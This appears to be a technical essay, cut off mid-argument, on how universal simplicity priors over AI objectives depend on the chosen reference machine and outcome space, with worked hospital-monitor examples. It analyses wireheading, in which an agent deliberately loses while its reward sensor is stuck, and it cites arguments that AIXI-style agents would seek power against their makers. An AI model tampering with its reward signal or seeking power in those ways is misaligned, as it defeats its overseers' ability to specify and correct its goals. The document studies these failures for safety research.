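# How universal priors over objectives depend on the reference machine and the ontology

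## What a universal prior over objectives is and why one might want it

A universal prior over objectives is a probability distribution that gives some weight to every objective a computer program could calculate, and more weight to objectives with shorter programs. An objective here is a function that assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for better outcomes. Economists call this a utility function, and machine learning researchers often call it a reward function.

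A universal prior over objectives combines ideas from algorithmic information theory and value learning. Algorithmic information theory, which Ray Solomonoff and Andrey Kolmogorov founded in the 1960s, defines the complexity of an object as the length of the shortest program that produces it. Solomonoff used this measure to assign a prior probability to each possible explanation of some data. Value learning is the study of agents that start out unsure what they ought to pursue and learn it from evidence. Such an agent holds a probability distribution over objectives, updates it as evidence arrives, and acts on the result. It needs a prior to start from, and one in Solomonoff's style is an obvious candidate.

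### Learning an objective by Bayes' rule

People train machines to learn objectives from data because objectives are hard to write down correctly. Even small errors in a specification can lead to bad results, according to the online essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, whereas machine learning is good at narrowing a vast space of hypotheses given data. But people care about much more than their actions can show, so a learner that watches behaviour must predict the rest of a person's values from a small sample. De Font-Reaulx (2025), a philosopher at the University of Michigan, calls this the value generalization problem. The learner's starting assumptions determine what it concludes about the values the sample leaves open.

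A hospital system might be unsure whether to value "patients recover" or "monitors read normal". It is then a little like someone who wants to help a friend without knowing what the friend needs, an analogy from the online post *Superintelligence 21*. Such a person would follow their best guess for now and try to learn more.

Bayesian inference turns this into a procedure. The learner begins with a class of candidate objectives and a prior, which assigns each candidate u a probability w(u). It also needs a likelihood P(e | u), the probability that evidence e would turn up if u were the right objective. When e arrives, the learner computes the posterior

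w(u | e) = w(u) · P(e | u) / Σ w(u′) · P(e | u′),

where the sum runs over all candidates u′. To choose an action, it works out how well the action would do under each objective, averages those scores with the posterior probabilities as weights, and takes the action with the highest average.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) gives a small example of a chess-playing agent with two candidate objectives. Both assign 0 to a neutral position, but the first assigns −1 to a lost game and the second assigns +1. The agent starts with probability 2/3 on the first and 1/3 on the second. The expected value of losing is then 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, which is less than 0, so the agent tries not to lose. If it loses anyway and receives a reward of 1, it rules out the first objective, which allowed only −1 for a loss, and assigns probability 1 to the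 second.

### The trouble with leaving an objective out

Suppose the true objective in the example instead gives a lost game 0. An agent that loses then receives 0, which both candidates rule out, so the denominator in Bayes' rule is zero and the posterior is undefined. A likelihood with some noise would avoid the division by zero, but the agent would still only divide its belief between two wrong objectives. The true objective has a prior probability of zero, and it stays at zero because Bayes' rule updates by multiplying the prior.

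Longer lists and continuous ranges do not necessarily help. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) discusses the same problem in ordinary statistics. A statistician who does not know what proportion of ravens is black may spread belief smoothly over every proportion from none to all. The hypothesis "all ravens are black" then has probability zero, and stays at zero however many black ravens the statistician sees.

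A narrow class of objectives is still sensible for many problems. In an example from *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), a learner infers someone's hidden objective from their choices among numbers between 1 and 9. It starts from a Gaussian process, a standard prior over curves, so every objective it considers is a curve over that interval. The class excludes anything else the person might care about. This is harmless when everybody agrees that only the number matters, but there is no agreed list of everything human values depend on.

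One might therefore want to include every computable objective, meaning every rule for scoring outcomes that is precise enough for a machine to follow. Objectives that no program can compute would still get zero probability, but an agent could not have evaluated them anyway.

Because the class is infinite, a prior can't give every objective the same probability. If each got the same positive probability, the total would be infinite, and if each got zero, the total would be zero. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) makes this argument for environments, and it applies unchanged to objectives. Only finitely many objectives can have a probability above one in a million, or above any other positive threshold. Solomonoff suggested giving more weight to the simpler members of a class. According to Hutter, the Bayesian framework leaves both the class and the prior open, with only informal advice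 on how to pick them, and Solomonoff filled this gap with a single class for all problems of induction and a single rule for the weights.

### Programs, code length and the prior

The rule relies on a measure of simplicity, which is defined relative to a computer. A Turing machine is a mathematical model of a computer that carries out one fixed procedure. A universal Turing machine can carry out any procedure, because its input begins with a description of the machine to imitate. It is roughly like a laptop running Python with unlimited memory. The reference machine is the universal machine chosen for writing and measuring programs.

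Programs for the reference machine should be prefix-free, which means that no program is the beginning of another. Telephone numbers work this way, so callers don't have to signal that they have finished dialing. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* gives one way to make descriptions prefix-free, which is to put each description's length in front of it, in a code that shows where the length ends.

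The restriction ensures that the weights sum to at most 1. Suppose fair coin flips supply the bits of a program one by one. The chance of getting a particular program of n bits is 2^−n, and no two programs can both come up in one series of flips, so the chances can't sum to more than 1. For the programs 0, 10 and 110, the sum is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 = 7/8. Solomonoff's prior over data has the same form. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) defines it as the probability that a universal machine's output starts with a given string when coin flips fill its input tape.

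The code length of an object, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it on the reference machine. A string of a million zeros has a short one ("print 0 a million times"), whereas the record of a million coin tosses will almost certainly need a program about as long as itself. For an objective u, K(u) is the length of the shortest program that reads a description of an outcome and returns its score. The universal prior over objectives is then

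w(u) proportional to 2^−K(u).

Under this prior, an objective whose program is ten bits shorter than another's starts with 1,024 times the weight. Ten observations that are each twice as probable under the second objective would make the weights equal. If the evidence doesn't distinguish between the two objectives, the ratio stays at 1,024.

A variant counts every program that computes an objective, not only the shortest, so an objective gains weight when more programs compute it. *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity* uses this variant for hypotheses about data and finds that it does differ from the shortest-program version. The variant is arguably easier to justify, but it lacks the invariance theorem's guarantee for K that changing the machine changes code lengths by at most a constant.

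Both versions are incomputable. Some programs run for ever, and no general test can identify them, so nobody can be sure of having found the shortest program that works. One reason to want a prior that no learner could use is that value learning is partly a problem of definition. *What is ambitious value learning?* allows "hopelessly impractical schemes" as long as they specify what a system with unlimited computing power ought to do, and leaves approximation for later. Solomonoff took much the same view of induction. Hutter quotes him calling algorithmic probability, despite its being incomputable, "a kind of 'Gold Standard' for induction systems".

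The other part is a guarantee about prediction error. Suppose a fixed program generates the data, and a predictor averages the forecasts of all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. Its error at each step is one minus the probability it gave to the symbol that came next. Hutter shows that these errors, summed over the whole infinite sequence, never exceed ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. If w = 2^−K, where K is the code length in bits, the bound is about 0.69 × K, so the total error for a process with a code length of 100 bits is at most about 69. No narrower class of hypotheses gives this guarantee for every computable sequence.

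However, the guarantee is about predicting data, and an objective alone doesn't predict any. Each of Solomonoff's hypotheses is a program that prints the data, so it already specifies a likelihood. An objective such as "patients recover" only assigns numbers to outcomes. Predicting what a nurse will do next also requires an account of how objectives lead to evidence. When the evidence is a person's behaviour, that account is a planner, a mapping from the person's objective to their actions that includes their biases and errors.

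AIXI, Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reinforcement learner, gets round this by receiving its objective from outside, as a reward at each step, and maximising the sum of those rewards. It still treats every computable reward function as a hypothesis, alongside every computable environment, with simpler ones exponentially more likely at the start (*From AGI to ASI*, 2026). In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) cite the argument that such an agent would seek power even to the detriment of its makers, whatever rewards they gave it. They extend AIXI to objectives that score whole histories of interaction, but they leave the choice of objective to the user, whereas a value learner has to infer it.

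### Proposals for value learners

The term comes from Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*. Dewey objected that a reinforcement learning agent, built to maximise expected reward, has a goal that does not match any human goal. Dewey's value learner instead has a pool of possible utility functions. Each function scores a complete interaction history, meaning everything the agent has done and observed. The agent rates a possible future by averaging these scores, weighting each function by its probability given that history. According to the abstract, such agents can learn any initially unknown utility function, provided that the designer supplies "an idea of what constitutes evidence" about it. Most of the difficulty lies in meeting that condition, because the designer has to provide the pool, the starting weights and the rule connecting histories to utility functions. "Any" can therefore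 only mean any function in the pool.

Sezener (2015), in *Inferring Human Values for Safe AGI Design*, objected that Dewey had not specified how the agent should adjust its weights, and filled the gap with an explicit universal prior. The paper is four pages long, in the conference proceedings that Bieger, Goertzel and Potapov (2015) edited, *Artificial General Intelligence*. In it a person consists of two programs. The reward program, R, reads the person's latest observation and writes a reward. The agent program, A, reads the reward and the observation and writes an action, to which the environment responds with a new observation. The evidence is the complete record of one person's actions and observations. Each candidate R then receives the weight

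Σ 2^−(length of R + length of A),

where the sum runs over every A that would have produced exactly the recorded actions, given the observations and R's rewards. A reward program therefore does well if it is short and if short agent programs can account for the behaviour once it is in place.

This is as close as the early literature comes to a universal prior over human values. Most methods for inferring rewards from behaviour assume that the person acts optimally or nearly so, in a stationary and fully observable environment. Sezener drops these assumptions, remarking that assuming optimal behaviour ignores the whole literature on cognitive biases. But Sezener still identifies values with the output of a reward mechanism in the brain, citing areas such as the striatum, and many people would deny that what they value is whatever produces that signal. The objective is a function of the person's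 observations, so it doesn't directly depend on anything the person never notices. The designer also has to choose which people to learn from (Sezener suggests "good" members of society) and then adjust the learned values so that a robot values feeding people without valuing eating. Sezener calls this adjustment an open problem.

Everitt and Hutter define the objective as a function from states of the environment to rewards. The agent's evidence is the reward it observes, which is sent by a human or a program that knows the true objective and can see the state. The agent has a prior C(u) over objectives, and the likelihood is 1 if u assigns the observed reward to the current state and 0 otherwise. The same scheme works for other kinds of evidence. If the evidence is a person's action, the likelihood is the probability that someone with objective u would act that way, which a planner would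 supply.

Their main concern is wireheading, where an agent tampers with its own reward sensor. An unconstrained learner in the chess example would lose on purpose with its sensor stuck at 1, because it would then become certain that its objective is the one under which losing scores 1. The agent can predict its reward in two ways, from a model of the world that includes the sensor or from C, its beliefs about objectives. With a stuck sensor, the first predicts a reward of 1 almost surely and the second does not. To prevent tampering, Everitt and Hutter permit only actions after which the two predictions agree, and they prove that such an agent has no incentive to tamper. In their one-step setting, the value of an action then reduces to its average score under C(u), so the prior directly determines what the agent does.

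The designer must still supply C(u), along with the class of objectives and the model of the world. In a toy experiment with twenty states and ten objectives, each a combination of a constant, a straight line and a sine wave, Everitt and Hutter made a simplicity bias by hand. They sorted the objectives by whether the line or the wave was missing and gave each a weight inversely proportional to its place in the list. They left open whether Solomonoff-style distributions could serve for both of the agent's predictions and still agree closely enough for the theorem to hold. The difficulty will come from the choice of building blocks, which matters even with ten objectives, since someone who built functions from pieces other than lines and sine waves would have put the same ten in a different order.

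A universal prior replaces the handmade list with code length. Hutter calls Solomonoff's solution "essentially unique", but the data do not determine which reference machine or outcome space to use. Code length is measured on a particular machine. A machine with a built-in instruction for reading monitors may well give "monitors read normal" the shorter program, while one with a ready-made notion of health may give "patients recover" the shorter one. The outcome space is the set of things an objective can tell apart and assign numbers to. If the hospital system's outcomes are only monitor readings, no program can express "patients recover". Dewey used interaction histories, Sezener a person's observations, and Everitt and Hutter states of the environment. *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions* acknowledges at the outset that, for an agent that might find itself in any possible universe,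 it is not even obvious what kind of mathematical object to use.

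## What the invariance theorem guarantees and how large its constant can be

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of reference machine can change an objective's code length. For any two reference machines, there is a constant such that no object's code length on one exceeds its code length on the other by more than that many bits. Solomonoff published a version in 1964 and Kolmogorov another in 1965. The theorem is the usual answer to the complaint that code length is arbitrary because somebody has to pick the machine. How well it answers that complaint depends on the size of the constant and on whether the prior is used to predict data or to choose between objectives.

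### The theorem and its proof

Call the two machines U and V. An interpreter is a program that lets one machine run programs written for another, as a Python interpreter lets an ordinary processor run Python. Let c_UV be the length in bits of the shortest V-interpreter written for U, and c_VU the length of the shortest U-interpreter written for V. These are the compiler constants. Then for every object x,

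K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c_UV, and K_V(x) ≤ K_U(x) + c_VU.

To prove the first inequality, let p be the shortest program that outputs x on V, so p is K_V(x) bits long. Putting the V-interpreter in front of p gives a program that makes U simulate V on p and output x. This program is c_UV + K_V(x) bits long, so K_U(x), the length of the shortest program for x on U, is at most that. Exchanging U and V proves the second inequality.

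The same argument applies to objectives. The interpreter passes the description of the outcome to the program and returns the score. The combined programs are still prefix-free because each begins with the same interpreter.

The result is useful because the interpreter doesn't depend on x. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) illustrates this with LISP and Python. A single constant bounds the difference in length between the shortest LISP program and the shortest Python program for every string.

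The proof needs a machine that accepts an interpreter followed by an ordinary program, and some universal machines don't. For example, a machine that runs a program only if every bit appears twice can still compute anything computable, but its code lengths are double those of the machine it imitates, and no constant bounds the difference. The theorem therefore applies to additively optimal machines, meaning those whose code lengths exceed those of any other machine by at most a constant. Reference machines here are always of this kind.

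### What follows for the prior

The prior weight of an objective u is proportional to 2^−K(u), so changing K(u) by a constant number of bits changes the weight by a constant factor. Before normalization, the weight of u on U is between 2^−c_UV and 2^c_VU times its weight on V.

The odds between two objectives can shift by more than either weight. On U, the odds in favour of u₁ over u₂ are 2 to the power of K_U(u₂) − K_U(u₁). A move from V to U can lengthen the shortest program for u₂ by up to c_UV bits and shorten the one for u₁ by up to c_VU bits. The gap between them can therefore change by c_UV + c_VU bits, and the odds by a factor of

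2^(c_UV + c_VU),

which is 4^c if both constants equal c.

Suppose the hospital system's two candidate objectives have these code lengths:

| Objective | Bits on U | Bits on V | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "monitors read normal" | 100 | 125 | +25 |
| "patients recover" | 120 | 110 | −10 |

On U, the prior favours the monitors by 2^20, about a million to one. On V, it favours recovery by 2^15, or 32,768 to one. Neither code length changes by more than 25 bits, so both inequalities hold for these objectives with c = 25. The odds shift by a factor of 2^35, about 34 billion, which is well within the bound of 4^25, or 2^50. The same constants would also allow a machine on which the code lengths are 125 bits for the monitors and 95 for recovery, where the prior would favour recovery by about a billion to one. Depending on the machine, a learner could start out almost certain of either objective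 before seeing any patients, and the theorem would still hold.

With c = 25, the theorem guarantees that two objectives whose code lengths on U differ by more than 50 bits keep the same order on V. "Monitors read normal", at 100 bits on U, therefore stays ahead of every objective whose code length on U exceeds 150 bits, which is all but finitely many of them. But up to 2^150 objectives, or about 10^45, could have code lengths of 150 bits or less, and the theorem doesn't determine which of those rank ahead of "Monitors read normal" on V.

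The bound is also a worst case. If V added 25 bits to every objective's description, the odds between objectives would not change, because the added bits cancel. Two machines give different odds only to the extent that switching between them changes the description lengths of some objectives more than others. A large compiler constant allows the odds to differ but does not show that they do.

The constant can affect the odds between two objectives however long their codes are, because odds depend on the difference between code lengths, not on their ratio. A shift of 200 bits can reverse the ranking of two objectives of a million bits each as easily as that of two objectives of 300 bits each. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* gives the standard reassurance that the constant "may be large" but is irrelevant for long enough strings. That is right about the relative size of two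 code lengths, since 200 bits hardly matter to someone who wants to know whether a novel contains one million bits of information or two. But the code length of a given objective doesn't grow as data come in, so more data won't make the constant negligible beside it.

### Published sizes of interpreters

Kolmogorov doubted that anyone could choose a machine non-arbitrarily, but he expected the complexities given by reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen (2025) quote this remark in *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* and describe later work on the problem. In 1977 Leonid Levin, another founder of the field, proposed a concrete way of constructing machines and thought that one version would keep the constants within several tens of bits. He explained that hundreds might be too many because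 code length often appears in the exponent of important expressions, as it does in the universal prior, and only tens of bits are acceptable there in practice.

The smallest exact figures come from very sparse languages. *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic* (Tromp, 2006) encodes two of them as bit strings: the lambda calculus, in which every program and piece of data is a function, and combinatory logic, which has only two basic operations, S and K, and a way to apply one expression to another. Tromp's interpreter for combinatory logic, written in the lambda calculus, is 124 bits long.

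The reverse interpreter is probably longer, since Tromp finds the lambda calculus much more concise than the other language, and his interpreter for it takes 210 bits even when written in the lambda calculus itself. But if the reverse interpreter also took 124 bits, the odds between two objectives could differ by a factor of up to 2^248, or about 5 × 10^74, even though the two languages are closely related and among the simplest ever devised.

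Less closely related languages need longer interpreters. The International Obfuscated C Code Contest website has an interpreter for the binary lambda calculus in 650 bytes of C, which is 5,200 bits. The same page gives one written in the binary lambda calculus itself, which takes only 232 bits. A machine-code version described by justine (2022) takes 383 bytes. For ordinary programming languages, Bauwens and colleagues offer a rough analogy with 8-bit computers, on which an interpreter or compiler for a language such as Pascal could sometimes fit into a few kilobytes. This suggests constants of 10,000 to 100,000 bits.

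| Interpreter for | Written in | Size in bits | Largest change in a weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combinatory logic (Tromp) | Binary lambda calculus | 124 | about 10^37 |
| Binary lambda calculus (justine) | Machine code | 3,064 | about 10^922 |
| Binary lambda calculus (IOCCC) | C | 5,200 | about 10^1,565 |
| An ordinary language (Bauwens and colleagues) | Another ordinary language | 10,000 to 100,000 | about 10^3,010 to 10^30,103 |

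Each row covers only one direction, so the bound on the odds is even larger. But every figure is an upper limit on the true constant, because a shorter interpreter might exist. C is also an inefficient code, with eight bits per character. Even so, Kolmogorov's figure of hundreds of bits seems right only for languages designed to be tiny, and hundreds of bits are already enough to reverse almost any preference a prior might have.

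Statisticians would face the same difficulty if they used code lengths to judge evidence. Bauwens and colleagues consider someone who sees a thousand tails in a row and rejects the hypothesis that the coin is fair. Any other sequence of a thousand fair tosses is just as improbable, so the person must be rejecting the hypothesis because this sequence is simple. To take simplicity into account, one can multiply the sequence's probability by 2^C, where C is its code length, and treat the result as a p-value. A change of machine that adds 30 bits to C then multiplies the p-value by about a billion. Bauwens and colleagues see no practical hope of using any specific complexity function as a formal standard of proof in court, because the precision required seems "completely unrealistic".

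### Why no constant covers all machines

The theorem gives a constant for each pair of machines, but no single constant works for every pair. Let n be any number and x any string whose code length on U is more than n bits. Let V be a machine that prints x if its program is the single bit 0 and, if the program starts with 1, runs the rest as U would. Then x has a one-bit program on V, and V's interpreter for U is one bit long. But U's interpreter for V must be at least n bits long, because U could print x by running that interpreter followed by a 0. Since n was arbitrary, the constants have no upper limit. A designer could use the same construction to give a chosen objective a one-bit program.

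Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, call this result "more of a philosophical nuisance", because such a machine would have to be absurdly biased towards x. Most people would probably agree when x is a million random digits, but it is harder to call a machine absurdly biased when it shortens the description of "patients recover" by 30 bits because it has a built-in concept of health.

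*Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) points out that limiting the size of a Turing machine's table, the list of rules that determines what it does at each step, puts a common bound on the constants. Only finitely many tables are below a given size, so there is a largest constant among the pairs of machines they define. That constant may still be enormous, and someone has to choose the limit. Table size is also a measure of simplicity relative to one way of writing machines down. Attempts to identify a natural machine face the same circularity.

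### Whether a stricter definition of a good machine helps

We could also require more of a reference machine than additive optimality. Bauwens and colleagues examine the best-known stronger requirement, which goes back to Solomonoff. A machine U is universal in Solomonoff's sense if for every machine V there is a fixed string v such that U, given v followed by any program p, does exactly what V does with p. The string v is an interpreter for V, as in the proof of the invariance theorem. An optimal machine only needs programs that are at most a constant longer than V's, and these need not consist of a fixed string followed by V's program.

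Every universal machine is optimal, but not every optimal machine is universal. For example, we can alter a universal machine to accept only programs of even length, adding the prefix 1 or 01 to each original program to make its length even. Code lengths rise by at most two bits, so the altered machine is still optimal. But it can't imitate a machine that accepts every string, because it rejects half of the possible continuations of any prefix v.

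The stricter requirement excludes none of the stranger code lengths. Bauwens and colleagues prove that for every optimal machine there is a universal one that assigns exactly the same code length to every string. If d is large enough, a program that starts with d zeros is never the shortest program for its output, since a few bits are enough to state that there are d zeros. The proof therefore reassigns all such programs to run a universal machine. With d large enough, this creates no new shortest programs, and the old ones still work, so no code length changes. Bauwens and colleagues obtain the same result for prefix-free programs, the kind the universal prior uses.

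The strict definition thus leaves exactly as many options for choosing a prior as the loose one. These options also differ in arbitrary ways. Without the prefix-free condition, some universal machines make every code length even and others make every code length odd.

The paper also describes how to rebuild a machine so that chosen constants become small. The simplest case uses a single transformation A. If a program starts with 1, the new machine runs the rest as the old machine would. If it starts with 0, the new machine runs the rest on itself and then applies A to the result. Code lengths increase by at most one bit compared with the old machine, and on the new machine, the code length of a transformed object exceeds that of the original by at most one bit. Ten-bit prefixes extend the method to a hundred transformations at once. The method is meant to give explicit constants for proofs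 in combinatorics, but it also applies to objectives.

In the hospital example, let A replace each patient's condition with the monitor's reading before the objective assigns a score, which turns "patients recover" into "monitors read normal". Let B replace each monitor reading with what a working monitor would show for the patient's real condition, which turns "monitors read normal" into "patients recover". The new machine reserves the prefix 00 for A, 01 for B, and 1 for the programs of the old machine U. Each objective's code is now at most two bits longer than the other's, so the odds between them can't exceed 4 to 1, whereas on U they were a million to one. No code length has risen by more than one bit. Neither A nor B looks designed to favour one objective, and a designer might include both for convenience without noticing their effect on the prior.

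### The defence from convergence

Defenders of universal priors usually accept all this but reply that the choice of machine stops mattering once there are enough data. They rely on the bound of about 0.69 × K on total prediction error, which has a short proof in Hutter. If the predictor gives probability p to the symbol that comes next, its error of 1 − p is at most −ln p. Over many steps, the −ln p terms add up to minus the logarithm of the product of the p's, and that product is the probability the predictor gave to the whole sequence at the start. The product can't fall below w, the prior weight of the true hypothesis, so the total error can't exceed ln(1/w).

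A change of machine makes the true hypothesis at most c bits longer, so it adds at most 0.69 × c to the bound. This is about 17 for c = 25 and 86 for c = 124. Even a constant of 100,000 bits adds only about 69,000, spread over an infinite sequence. The bound grows linearly with the constant, whereas the odds can change exponentially with it, which explains why people who care about prediction worry less about it. Hutter considers a constant of 100 reasonable, and "maybe even" one of 2^30.

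Because the errors have a finite sum, they must shrink towards zero. This is true on both machines, so predictors that start from different machines converge on the same correct forecasts. Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar bound for random processes, in which the predictor's probabilities approach the true ones.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a more general form of this agreement in 1962. If two priors assign probability zero to the same events, their probabilities for every event, including events in the far future, converge as shared data accumulate. Convergence may fail for some sequences of data, but both priors assign probability zero to the set of those sequences. Universal priors meet the condition because, by the invariance theorem, each assigns every event at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the other assigns, so both assign zero to the same events.

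Rathmanner and Hutter conclude that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. By "short" Hutter means shorter than typical compilers. For any short sequence and any continuation, some machine has a prior that predicts that continuation, but this stops being true as the sequence grows. Both works recommend putting everything already known, perhaps the whole of science, before the new data. Even a small experiment then comes at the end of a very long sequence, so the choice among reasonable machines should make little difference to the forecast.

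This is a good reply for an ideal predictor. A library holds far more than 100,000 bits, so the data would soon outweigh the constants between ordinary languages. But the bound limits the total error and doesn't determine when it occurs. Suppose every emerald so far has been green, and one machine has a built-in shortcut for "green until next Tuesday and blue from then on". A predictor based on that machine may forecast every emerald correctly for years and then be badly wrong on Tuesday. The bound allows this because one large error fits easily within the total. More data reduce the number of such errors still to come, but a user can never be sure that the last one has passed.

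The defence also concerns forecasts of data. If two objectives lead to the same forecasts, the defence does not guarantee that the odds between them will become similar on different machines.

### Why computable approximations need not converge

Universal priors are incomputable, and their defenders' standard answer is to approximate them, for example by searching for short programs for a limited time and using the shortest found so far. Philosophers have noticed that this undermines the defenders' previous answer, that two universal priors must converge in their predictions, because two computable approximations to them need not converge.

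The reason is an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. For any computable predictor, one can build a sequence of bits that defeats it. Each bit is 1 if the predictor gives 1 a probability below one half, and 0 otherwise. The predictor never gives the correct bit a probability above one half, so its error at each step is at least one half and the total is infinite. Yet the sequence is computable, because the predictor is. A computable prior therefore gives probability zero to at least one computable sequence, the one built against it. The argument does not apply to an incomputable prior, because no program can carry out the construction against it.

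Different approximations can fail on different sequences. Suppose one prior treats every bit as a fair coin toss. Putnam's construction defeats it with an endless row of zeros, a sequence to which the prior gives probability zero. A second prior puts half its weight on coin tosses and half on "zeros for ever". Both are easy to compute. After ten zeros in a row, the second prior gives a probability of about 0.9995 to another zero, while the first still gives 0.5, as it will after ten million. As the zeros continue, the second prior's probability that they will go on for ever approaches one while the first prior's stays at zero, so their disagreement approaches the maximum. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart have shown that whenever one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal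 disagreement.

Universal priors converge with one another, but nobody can use them because they are incomputable. Computable approximations are usable, but the choice of reference machine may always influence them. Fixing the machine doesn't fully solve this problem, because two methods of approximating the same universal prior can also differ in what they rule out.

One could require all acceptable approximations to rule out the same things. They would then converge, but by Putnam's argument there would be computable patterns that none of them could ever learn, and a universal prior was meant to leave none out. Alternatively, one could insist that an agent's real prior is the incomputable one and that its computations are only a tool for estimating it. This would avoid the dilemma if an agent could hold such a prior, but a physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable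 one. The estimates are also of limited use. Some procedures produce estimates that eventually settle on the ideal predictor's probabilities, but they don't necessarily get closer at every step, so a user can't tell how good the current estimate is.

The dilemma removes a guarantee, but it does not show that approximations usually diverge. The proof of the error bound works for any prior, computable or not, that gives the true hypothesis a positive weight. If two approximations both include the truth, both will eventually predict well and agree with each other. Designers might reasonably expect this for familiar kinds of data, where they have a fair idea of which patterns to include. But no usable prior guarantees it for every computable truth. That guarantee would have been especially useful for value learning, since nobody can list in advance everything that human values depend on.

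## Why evidence may not correct the machine's preference among objectives

A designer can pick a reference machine that puts nearly all of the prior probability on any objective they like. Evidence can undo this bias quite quickly if the favoured objective and the true one often imply different observations for the learner. If they always imply the same observations, the odds between them never change, however much the learner sees.

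### A machine rigged for one objective

Let u* be any objective and n a positive integer. The machine V outputs u* on each of n short programs: 0, 10, 110 and so on, up to n − 1 ones followed by a zero. If a program starts with n ones, V runs the rest as the machine U would.

V is universal because it can run every program for U with n extra bits. But when coin flips supply the program, V outputs u* unless the first n flips all come up 1, which has probability 2^−n. A prior that counts every program therefore gives u* at least 1 − 2^−n of its probability. For n = 10, u* gets at least 99.9%, and all other computable objectives share the rest. If the prior counts only the shortest program for each objective, u* still gets at least 99.8%.

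Suppose the designer of the hospital system rigs V for "monitors read normal", with n = 10. That objective's code length falls from 100 bits to 1, and the code length of "patients recover" rises from 120 bits to 130, so the odds favoring "monitors read normal" over "patients recover" rise from 2^20 to 2^129. Rigging V for "patients recover" instead gives odds of 2^109 in its favor. The odds between any two other objectives are the same as on U, so someone who checked V by comparing thousands of familiar objectives would notice nothing odd unless the rigged objective, u*, was among them.

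The same construction shows that, without a further assumption about the reference machine, we cannot make general claims about how often a simplicity prior leads to dangerous objectives. Suppose that training leaves an AI system with an objective that passes a set of tests, and that a few of the objectives that pass would be catastrophic to pursue. We can model the system's objective as a random draw from a simplicity prior restricted to the objectives that pass. If even one catastrophic objective passes, we can choose it as u*, and the probability of catastrophe is then at least 1 − 2^−n. If we instead choose a harmless objective that passes, the probability is at most 1/(2^n − 1). The choice of machine can therefore make the estimated risk as close to 0 or to 1 as one likes.

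One fair objection is that the trick is well known, though people who recommend simplicity priors for their objectivity tend to pass over it. A better objection is that simplicity priors model learned objectives poorly. Training data are massive, so a learned objective could be about as complex as the data, and it seems unsafe to assume otherwise when a catastrophe is possible. How much this helps depends on how far the data can shift the odds between objectives.

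### How much feedback cancels a bias

*The Bayesian Way* (2025) explains that, for two hypotheses, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the Bayes factor, the ratio of the data's probabilities under the two hypotheses. Taking base-2 logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so we can measure evidence in bits, as we do code length.

Suppose raters compare pairs of outcomes and pick the better one 75% of the time. When two objectives disagree about a pair, the rater's choice is three times as probable under the objective that it matches. It therefore moves the odds by log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Three times in four it moves them towards the true objective, and otherwise away from it, so the average gain is

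0.75 × 1.58 − 0.25 × 1.58 ≈ 0.79 bits.

A 20-bit bias, such as U's million to one in favour of the monitors, thus takes about 25 comparisons to cancel. Another 13 or so bring the odds to a thousand to one in favour of the true objective. These are averages, and after 25 comparisons the odds could easily favour either objective by 7 bits, or about 130 to one.

By this measure, even the rigged machine is easy to correct. But the calculation counts only pairs on which the objectives disagree, and such pairs may be rare:

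| Bias against the true objective | Disagreement on every pair | On one pair in 1,000 | On one pair in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 bits (machine U) | 25 | 25,000 | 25 million |
| 129 bits (rigged machine) | 163 | 163,000 | 163 million |
| 10,000 bits | 12,600 | 12.6 million | 12.6 billion |
| 100,000 bits | 126,000 | 126 million | 126 billion |

The last two rows use the range that Bauwens and colleagues suggest for interpreters between ordinary programming languages. A designer who collects 10,000 ratings would overcome the rigged machine's bias if the objectives disagreed on every pair, but not U's much smaller bias if they disagreed only on the one pair in a thousand where a sensor came loose.

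Studies of human agreement offer a rough check on the assumed accuracy of 75%. In *TaP* (2025), agreement between human annotators approached 80%, against a comparison figure of 60 to 75%. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. Agreement is not the same as accuracy, but if two judgments are independent and each is right with probability p, they agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². An agreement of 68% then implies that p is 80%, which would reduce the 25 comparisons to 17.

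However, the raters may not be independent. If they all judge patients by their monitors, they will agree almost perfectly, and their ratings will be evidence for the wrong objective.

Choosing between two given objectives is also much easier than finding the right one among many. A rater's answer provides at most one bit of information, or about 0.19 bits if a quarter of the answers are wrong. At that error rate, identifying one objective among 2^120 equally likely candidates takes at least about 640 comparisons, even if the learner chooses every pair perfectly.

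*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) applies a bound of this kind to the whole problem of specifying an objective. It shows that a designer's message must have at least as many bits as the mutual information between the true objective and the one the agent ends up with, which is roughly how much knowing one tells us about the other. It then argues that a safe objective would take a prohibitively large number of bits for a very capable agent whose objective is fixed and scores only outcomes. But mutual information is relative to a prior over what the designer might want, so the required number of bits also depends on the choice of prior.

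### Objectives that no evidence can separate

Two objectives are observationally equivalent if they give every piece of evidence the learner will ever receive the same probability. For such a pair the average gain per comparison is zero, and the table would need a column of infinities. The argument that evidence may never correct the machine rests on pairs of this kind:

1. Evidence changes the odds between two objectives only by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to it.
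2. Some different objectives, u and v, are observationally equivalent.
3. The odds of u to v therefore stay at 2^(K(v) − K(u)), their prior value, whatever the evidence.
4. K(v) − K(u) depends on the reference machine.
5. The learner may face situations in which u and v favour different actions.
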